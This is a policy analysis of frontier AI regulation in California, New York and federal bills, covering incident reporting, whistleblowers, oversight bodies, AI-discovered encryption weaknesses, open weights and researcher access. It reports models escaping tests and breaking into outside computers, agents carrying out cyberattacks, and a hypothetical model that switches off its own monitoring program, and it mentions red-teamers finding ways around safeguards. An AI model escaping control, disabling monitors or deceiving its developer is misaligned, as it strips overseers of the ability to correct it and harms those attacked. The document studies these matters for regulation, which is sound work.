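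New York will also charge large developers for the cost of the office that supervises them. The fees give the office a steady income, but it is new and small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the office's first full-time hire in September, about three months before the law takes effect.

Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must normally describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may pass them to legislators, though CalMatters (2025) warns that these copies may also be redacted.

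The public will get only an anonymized yearly summary, so a customer who reads that a company lost control of a model won't know which company it was. Officials may also make the summary vague, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the company from a detailed description.

### What SB 53's first year showed

The law's definition of a critical safety incident excluded much of what worried people in 2026. Suppose a model escapes from a test, breaks into a hospital chain's computers and does $40 million of damage without hurting anyone. The damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, and if that deception happened outside a test designed to provoke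 it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law therefore probably did not cover the real break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but both companies disclosed them anyway. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold for this reason. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend a definition that includes incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

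Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier version of the act that required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. The March amendments replaced this with California's narrower definition.

SB 53's high threshold fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policy, by trusting companies to manage those risks while giving government a way to check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These are good arguments for disclosure, but a state that receives reports mainly about disasters will learn little from near misses, which are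 much more common.

SB 53 has made some previously voluntary disclosures compulsory, and it gave New York and Illinois a model to copy. The effect of its incident reports is much harder to judge. California had not released its official reporting system in February, and it does not seem to have published a count of the reports since. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell whether developers reported no incidents, reported several, or failed to report some.

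Late amendments had already weakened the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Making the assessments confidential mattered more than it may have seemed to, because the 2026 break-ins began during testing inside the companies.

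Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but in November 2026 his administration published recommendations that revive parts of it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, licensed auditors, and a state power to shut down a dangerous system if its developer refuses to act. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals, and the legislature does not return until December 7.

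### Employees who report a danger that breaks no law

An employee may see a danger months before it causes an incident. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it, but a legal right to report dangers would be more reliable than bad publicity.

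SB 53 protects an employee who reports a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, whether or not they violate the law. If the company punishes the employee and the report contributed to that decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

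SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the amendments for narrowing eligibility. The protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who talked to METR, as Tomek Korbak did at OpenAI, could not rely on it for that conversation.

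Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026, before they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would protect all employees and independent contractors of AI companies, but only if they reported a violation of federal AI law. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

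Suppose an engineer who maintains training software notices that a new model sometimes switches off the program that monitors it. Her managers know but decide to use the model anyway. Their framework makes no promise about monitoring, so they have broken no rule. The federal draft would not protect her if she reported the danger. SB 53 would not either, because managing such risks isn't her job, though it could if she worked on the safety team. California's general whistleblower law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it may not cover her.

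This gap is serious because there is little AI law, and it lets companies write many of their own rules. If a developer's framework requires little, its employees have fewer violations to report. The same wording would protect many more people in banking or aviation, where detailed rules cover most dangerous conduct.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close most of this gap. It would also protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not seem to have passed. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, judging by the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Lori Trahan's office.

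Companies worry that a test based on danger would let employees leak secrets over ordinary disagreements about risk. That is a fair concern, but it applies mostly to disclosures to the press. A mistaken report does much less damage when it goes to an official who must keep it confidential. California's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, though they would not necessarily help an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety.

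No employee seems to have tested SB 53's protections in court yet. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about employees' reports, but a low number of reports could mean either that companies were behaving well or that their staff were afraid to report.

### Who checks the officials?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies. If a testing agency is lenient with a developer, or a minister punishes one for its politics, the main checks are older institutions that legislators designed for government in general.

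**Legislative hearings** can get people to say in public what they would otherwise say only in private. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The hearing put an auditor's own account of this pressure on the record. A month later, Governor Newsom's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, though the hearing may have had little influence on them, since one of the advisers, Gillian Hadfield, had studied private regulators for years. Hearings are less effective at checking an administration whose party controls the committee, because the majority normally decides whom to summon.

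**Audit offices** are more independent. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The office can examine an agency's records and publish what it finds, but it can't make the agency change anything, and Congress often chooses what it studies. The Great American AI Act would have the office list federal rules that unduly burden AI innovation and examine whether developers protect their model weights adequately. The first task is based on the assumption that too much regulation is the main problem. The office would learn more about capture by studying how CAISI responded when a test went badly.

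**Inspectors general** work inside agencies, where they can question staff and read internal email. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general explained why the commission had let the Davis-Besse plant keep running. But a president can remove most inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general considering an investigation of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would presumably weigh the risk of being fired.

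**Public-records law** lets anyone request documents from an agency, and a court can order their release. The federal Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for classified information, confidential business information and internal deliberations, which together cover most communications between a developer and an agency. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use by ruling that an agency no longer had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. An agency can now generally withhold information that a company keeps private and gave to the government on the understanding that officials would keep it private too. The unpublished framework for testing models is an example of how little a request may produce.

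American **conflict-of-interest rules** require senior officials to disclose their investments and make it a crime for them to work on a matter that affects their own finances unless they get a waiver. After leaving, most senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year, and they can never represent a company in a specific case they worked on for the government. They can still join an AI company the next day and advise colleagues who do the lobbying.

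Waivers can remove much of this protection. In 2025 the White House gave them to David Sacks, who kept some of his technology investments while advising the president. In November of that year, The New York Times reported that he had 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks said he had complied with the ethics rules. Published waivers at least let outsiders judge whether a conflict was too large to accept.

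Ethics rules also don't cover influential people who never hold office. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, strongly influenced SB 53. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. Cuéllar also worked on *Trust but Verify*, as did Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, now at the California emergency office that receives SB 53's incident reports. None of this suggests their advice was dishonest, and the office needs people who understand the subject. But a cooling-off rule for officials would not apply to outside advisers, so it would help if governments asked them to disclose any job talks with AI companies.

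The Great American AI Act would require both the agency's head and any outside fellow or consultant to certify, before the outsider does AI work for the agency, that the outsider will not perform inherently governmental functions. The outsider could not formally decide whether a model was safe, but could still write the memo that an official signs to make that decision.

### How to check a secret

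Classification and trade-secret rules weaken all these institutions. A journalist can't see the evidence, a witness can't discuss it at a public hearing, and an auditor may have to leave it out of a report. The 2009 executive order on classification forbade officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider can't easily tell when they have done so. Trade secrets are worse in one respect, because the company that wants the secrecy also decides what to treat as secret.

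The usual remedy is to let a few trusted legislators see the secret material. Congress's intelligence committees do this, and a similar group could read CAISI's classified test results. But its members might discover something wrong and be unable to tell the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain why. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing the public that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the program two years later. The committee's access had not been enough to change the policy while it was secret.

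Public summaries help if the people under scrutiny can't control when the summaries are published. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sends its reports to the prime minister before publication. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, after the December 2019 general election. A committee overseeing AI tests could have the right to publish an unclassified summary after 30 days unless a judge agreed to a longer delay.

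Delayed publication suits information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive only for a while. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. AI develops faster, so CAISI could reasonably publish much of its reasoning about a model 18 months after testing it, leaving out any methods that would still help an attacker. Publication would come too late to stop a bad model release, but officials might be more careful if they knew others would eventually read their reasoning.

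### Would the states write fifty conflicting rules?

A federal law pre-empts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter, and AI companies have wanted this for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a ban to a defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge burdensome state laws, so that companies would not face "50 discordant" standards.

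The two bills from Obernolte and Trahan would pre-empt different state laws. The Great American AI Act would override state laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models, but not laws about how people use them, and this pre-emption would end after three years. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, and mentions no end date. Under both bills, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports.

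Pre-emption could also affect whistleblowers. SB 53's employee protections might survive the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't mention them. But if the act displaced the transparency rules, reporting a violation of those rules would have little effect.

The fear of conflicting state rules has some basis. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer said that more than 1,000 pending bills created a real danger of a patchwork of confusing and costly rules. Tech Times puts the number at 1,561 in 45 states by March 2026. But most bills never become law, and many of these deal with AI in hiring, pricing or chatbots for children, so the totals are weak evidence of whether states impose conflicting rules on frontier developers.

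California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that are converging. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law another unique standard, but notes that it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in the three states' laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

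California's and New York's different reporting deadlines don't conflict, because a company that reports within 72 hours meets both. Both states also let their agencies accept a federal reporting standard that is roughly as strict as their own, or stricter. If the federal government adopted one, a developer could follow a single set of reporting rules in both states.

Duplicate state filings do cost money. If all 50 states required a quarterly filing, and each filing took 40 hours of work at $200 an hour, the total would be $1.6 million a year. That is about 0.3% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. The expense would be a nuisance, but a very minor one for the largest companies.

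The better argument for pre-emption is about rules California may adopt next. If California orders a developer to shut down a model, people in Texas will probably lose it too, although they can't vote for California's governor. Thierer argues that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a constitutional version of this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, saying that some state bills impose costs on other states that far outweigh the local benefits. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, which would profit from lighter rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states, so the constitutional argument looks weaker than the democratic one.

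### Are several regulators harder to capture?

Opponents of pre-emption argue that without it, a company that wins over one regulator would still have to deal with the others. Suppose each of three regulators has a 50% chance of being too lenient to stop a dangerous practice, and any one of them can stop it alone. The chance that all three fail is 12.5% if they decide independently, but 50% if two of them copy the third.

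States have so far copied a good deal from one another. California cut back its bill after lobbying, and New York then rewrote its own to match. A developer that influenced the California text therefore got much of the benefit in New York without persuading anyone there. But New York kept its shorter deadline, and Illinois added audits.

State regulators may also go easy on local employers, as state bank examiners did, and California has more to lose from a slump in AI than any other state. But California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, while the federal government was still relying on voluntary promises. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the same week, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company that had won over the White House would still have had to deal with both attorneys general.

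Having many regulators also creates more opportunities for overreach. A governor with an emergency shutdown power could use it against a company for political reasons, just as a commerce secretary could. Newsom is widely expected to run for president and has used AI safety to attack Trump. Any state shutdown power should therefore have limits like those on the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would keep most of the benefit of having several regulators. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the Great American AI Act would instead make the federal standard the most that states could require. Congress could reasonably reserve for the federal government a few decisions, such as shutting down a model nationwide, and leave states free to demand more disclosure. It could also make pre-emption end automatically if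 the federal agency failed to license auditors or publish reports on time. At present, a commerce official could fail to act while federal law prevented the states from acting.

### Can ordinary people have a direct say?

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence and make recommendations. The members don't need campaign donations or jobs in the industry, so companies have fewer ways to influence them. Several groups have tried this for AI, but it has had little effect on government decisions so far.

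In November 2023, a British nonprofit called Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI the week of the Bletchley Park summit. The Sortition Foundation, which specializes in selection by lottery, chose 11 people to roughly reflect the British public. They attended talks on AI, questioned experts and discussed what they had heard. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and help for workers whose jobs would change. The panel presented its conclusions on November 3, too late to change the joint declaration that governments had published on November 1, the summit's first day.

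In a larger exercise the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The organizers recruited participants to broadly match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted online on one another's suggestions, casting more than 38,000 votes. They did not meet each other or hear from experts, so the exercise was closer to an interactive survey than an assembly.

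About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the public's principles and found it about as capable as a similar model trained on the company's principles, and less biased. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

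That is a real effect, and more than the British panel had. But Anthropic asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should build more powerful models or who should be able to stop it. It also decided which suggestions to adopt. A government could similarly limit the question by asking an assembly how to make AI testing more efficient when the public would rather discuss whether testing should be compulsory. Organizers also choose the experts who advise an assembly. Many of the best-informed experts on frontier AI work for developers, so companies could have the same information advantage over the assembly that they have over regulators.

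A sponsor can reduce these problems by letting an independent group choose the experts, letting members change the question, and promising a response in advance. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected citizens whether to change its voting system, and promised to put any proposal they made to a referendum. They proposed a new system, and 57.7% of voters supported it in 2005, just short of the 60% required. A government convening an assembly on AI could promise a legislative vote on the assembly's main recommendation, or at least a written reply within 60 days that gave reasons for anything it rejected.

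## What happens to open research when companies and governments share secrets?

Citizens, journalists and legislators can challenge an AI developer or an agency only if independent experts can tell them whether its claims are true. These experts rely on published findings, open-weight models they can run themselves, and tests of the closed models that companies sell access to. Secrecy affects each of these differently. For example, a company can delay a paper by a year, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

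### Two discoveries about encryption

In late 2026, the public learned that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and private messages secret. The findings came in two sets, which the companies handled very differently.

The first set concerned lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. Two new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard lattice problems to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic showed its results to several outside cryptographers on November 16, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and published four papers on November 30. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reported that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. Reviewers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic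 has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in such cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

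| | Lattice papers | Findings confirmed on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw them before the public | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government and some others under secrecy |
| What the public received | Four full papers with proofs | A warning and advice to upgrade |
| Who can check the claims | Anyone with the expertise | People the companies or governments choose |
| Danger to systems in use | None in practice | Real, but not immediate |

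Publication matters because these claims are hard to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, since a company can release the code and let anyone see whether it recovers secret keys. A subtle speedup is harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof needs human experts to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. In July, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of a common cipher, but two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the method, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

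The public has to trust the companies, and the agencies they told, about the December findings. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that a British official said the discovery was new and valid. This confirmation is useful, but the official's agency is part of GCHQ, the NSA's close partner. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one brief statement with no technical details. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the outside experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

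Even the lattice disclosure drew complaints. Rumors spread for days before the papers came out, and Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who didn't wait.

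Two weeks of private review seems reasonable for a result this technical. Anthropic could have said earlier that the lattice papers were harmless, but a broader promise that encryption was safe would have been misleading if the company already knew about the other weaknesses. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* makes the related point that reassurance about one published result does not extend to other discoveries.

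### Who decides when the public finds out?

No American law specifies who decides when a developer should publish a finding like this. In practice the developer decides, after talking to officials whose goodwill it needs.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine AI cryptography research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarizes a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work at the agency's request. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the joint statement suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are still running tests. Both accounts could be true if a few approved people have continued the work.

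Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, a first look at significant findings, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the effort to a secret regulatory regime. The comparison is fair in one respect, because companies seem to have changed their research in response to requests that the public couldn't read and no court had reviewed.

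As with unpatched software flaws, the NSA may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders would, because it also breaks foreign codes. For example, in 1974, IBM researchers working on a federal encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. By then, designers elsewhere had produced ciphers that the method could break, such as Japan's FEAL.

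Secrets probably won't last 16 years now that AI can do the searching. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that an adversary finds the same weakness independently. After *n* months, the chance that the adversary has it is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

which comes to 31% after one year, 52% after two and 84% after five. The 3% is invented, but two American companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so the true figure may well be higher. Secrecy gives defenders some time, and it is worth much less if they don't use that time to upgrade.

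An outside panel such as the Cryptography Incident Review Group can advise on how long to wait, but the group's members are volunteers with no legal authority, and they can assess only what a company shows them. Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two House Democrats requested a classified briefing from the companies and agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

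Eurasia Review proposes that independent reviewers publish short, dated assessments of what is known, what must stay confidential and what people should do. This would suit the December findings well. A few cryptographers with no stake in the companies could see the evidence and tell the public whether the official warning was about right, without revealing the method.

### How far the law lets officials stop publication

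The NSA mostly has to ask because American courts rarely let the government forbid a publication in advance. The best-known exception came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

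The order lasted about six months. A newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether the order had been constitutional. The case therefore supports a ban only weakly, and it depended on an unusual law that has no equivalent for cryptography or AI.

*Bernstein v. United States* is closer to the present dispute. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, that he needed an arms-export license to publish the code of an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued. A trial judge ruled that the code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000,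 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

A paper describing a new attack on encryption would probably get at least as much protection as Bernstein's program. Model weights might get less, because people can't learn much from reading billions of numbers, the way programmers learn how something works from reading its source code. The Supreme Court has not decided either question.

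Export law also exempts most academic work as fundamental research. Scientists need no license to share results they intend to publish, as long as they haven't accepted restrictions on publication. Suppose a professor and an Indian student study a model's weaknesses. The exemption generally applies if they are free to publish, but it may not if the professor signs an agreement letting a developer or an agency withhold the results. Explaining controlled technology to the student could then count as an export to India. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which also covered the company's foreign employees, showed how disruptive such a restriction can be.

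The NSA's proposal for clearances could give it much of the control over researchers' publications that it would struggle to get from a court. Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't simply declare a company's discovery secret. But people who accept a clearance sign agreements that restrict what they may publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, even though his book contained no classified information.

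### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could obey the June order because its models run on computers that it or its business partners control. If it had released the weights, anyone with a copy and enough hardware could have kept using them. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that other people run, see how they are used or cut off access to them. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them publicly within about a week.

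Safeguards can be easy to remove. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model a little further.

Controls on American companies also don't bind foreign developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best closed models on sale. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects today's most dangerous capabilities to eventually reach open models that run on ordinary computers, unless somebody intervenes.

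A gap of a few months is still useful if hospitals and software makers get early access to the closed models and repair their systems in that time. But a government can't safely assume that an ability will stay rare because six companies have promised to guard it. Banning American websites from hosting Chinese model weights would not help much, since foreign hackers could get them elsewhere. It would mostly inconvenience Americans, including the researchers who look for hidden flaws in Chinese models.

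The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, for publishing research on security vulnerabilities in Chinese models. Anyone who doubts CAISI's results on an open-weight model can download the model and repeat the tests, which they can't do with an unreleased American model.

In 2024 another part of the Commerce Department concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It compared open models with the tools people already had. That is still the right comparison, but the result may be different now, because 2026 models are much better at hacking and mathematics.

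### How two laws treat open weights

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, doesn't ban open weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a significant change in how a developer offers a model that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had sold access to a closed model would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. The bill also requires large developers to protect their non-public weights from theft, but not their public ones.

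This is a sensible way to treat a release, but it has a gap. The developer could publish the report on the same day as the weights, and its verifier only has to report every six months. An adverse report could therefore arrive after thousands of people had downloaded the model. An emergency order might stop the developer from offering more downloads, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had.

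The bill's wording on fine-tuning could cause trouble for universities. The 10²⁶ computing operations that define a frontier model include "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a professor downloads an open model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that computing, the bill could be read as making the professor a frontier developer, who must publish reports and faces fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The sponsors presumably meant to count only the professor's own computing, and they should make that explicit in the bill.

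The EU's rules on this problem are clearer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The AI Act also exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

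### Would compliance costs shut out universities and small developers?

Critics of AI laws often argue that only large companies can afford to comply. We can test this by estimating training costs. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. Smaller runs cost proportionally less.

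| Threshold in operations | What it triggers | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The EU's guideline for a general-purpose model | $139,000 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | $13.9 million |
| 10²⁶ | The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier | $139 million |

A university with 1,000 such chips would need about eight years to reach the American threshold. If Congress fixed the bill's wording on fine-tuning, few academic teams would therefore have any duties under it. If the lowest tier's reports cost a developer $500,000 for each model, they would add less than 0.4% to the cost of computing.

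The smallest company in the next tier would have spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned about $50 million in revenue. If the framework and annual audits cost $5 million a year, the three-year total would be $15 million, or 1.5% of the company's AI spending and 30% of its revenue. That is a large share of revenue, but a company that spends 20 times its revenue on AI already depends on money from investors.

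Small developers have more reason to worry about the EU's lowest threshold. A $100,000 compliance bill would add 72% to the computing cost of a model trained with 10²³ operations. The open-source exemption should reduce that bill substantially, and the Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. A small company that sells access to a closed model gets neither exemption.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds therefore seem unlikely to crush small competitors, at least for now. If the price of computing falls to a quarter of its current level, a run above the lowest threshold will cost about $35 million, and more developers will cross it. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds, but a commerce official who wanted to protect large companies could choose not to.

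### What stops outsiders from testing closed models

A researcher who wants to test a closed model usually has to agree to the developer's terms of service. These often prohibit getting around safeguards, which is what a safety researcher needs to attempt. The developer's software may automatically close an account after a series of dangerous requests. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after his tests produced near-copies of film scenes.

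The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage research. American anti-hacking law punishes unauthorized access to computers, and copyright law forbids breaking some technical protections. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover tests for problems such as racial bias. In a copyright case, OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to "hack" its products, though the newspaper said it had only been looking for evidence of copying.

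In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who test AI models. It reasoned that most of the difficulties researchers described came from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption couldn't fix. That reasoning was probably correct, but the decision left researchers with much the same difficulties.

Security fears are leading to new restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will hinder criminals, but also professors who test encryption. In June, security experts worried that the government's treatment of Anthropic would discourage companies from building tools for defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

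Foreign researchers may have even less access. Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* reports complaints from Chinese researchers that asking security questions can lead to identity checks or suspended accounts. The Chinese state-owned newspaper uses the complaints to argue for domestic models, but the restrictions it describes are plausible.

Governments can also keep the results of independent tests from the public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a two-day exercise organized by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST never published its report on the exercise. People familiar with the report said the agency wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly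 kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Before testers start working with an agency, they should therefore get the right to publish their own results.

### Safe harbors and access for vetted researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they tested in good faith, avoided harming users and reported flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension for the same work. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue does little to help someone who has lost access to the model.

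A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so someone has to decide who qualifies. If the developer decides, it can turn away its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants instead, or that developers could at least explain suspensions and let an independent reviewer hear appeals.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice already promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, with some exceptions, and not to retaliate against good-faith testing. They generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An American law could copy these terms, which are more generous than the ones OpenAI gave its embedded assessors.

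Researchers' access to models should depend on how dangerous their research is. Someone studying political bias needs only the ordinary model and a promise that the account will stay open. A university team that tests models' hacking abilities could get a version with weaker safeguards, as long as it kept logs and secured its computers. A few specialists could study pathogens or unpublished attacks on encryption inside a secure facility. The FRONTIER Act would make this access easier in one way, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment and so would not require a public report.

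An independent panel with published criteria should choose the researchers and give written reasons when it rejects an applicant. Europe has a similar system for the largest online platforms. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for the platforms' internal data, so the platforms don't choose who studies them.

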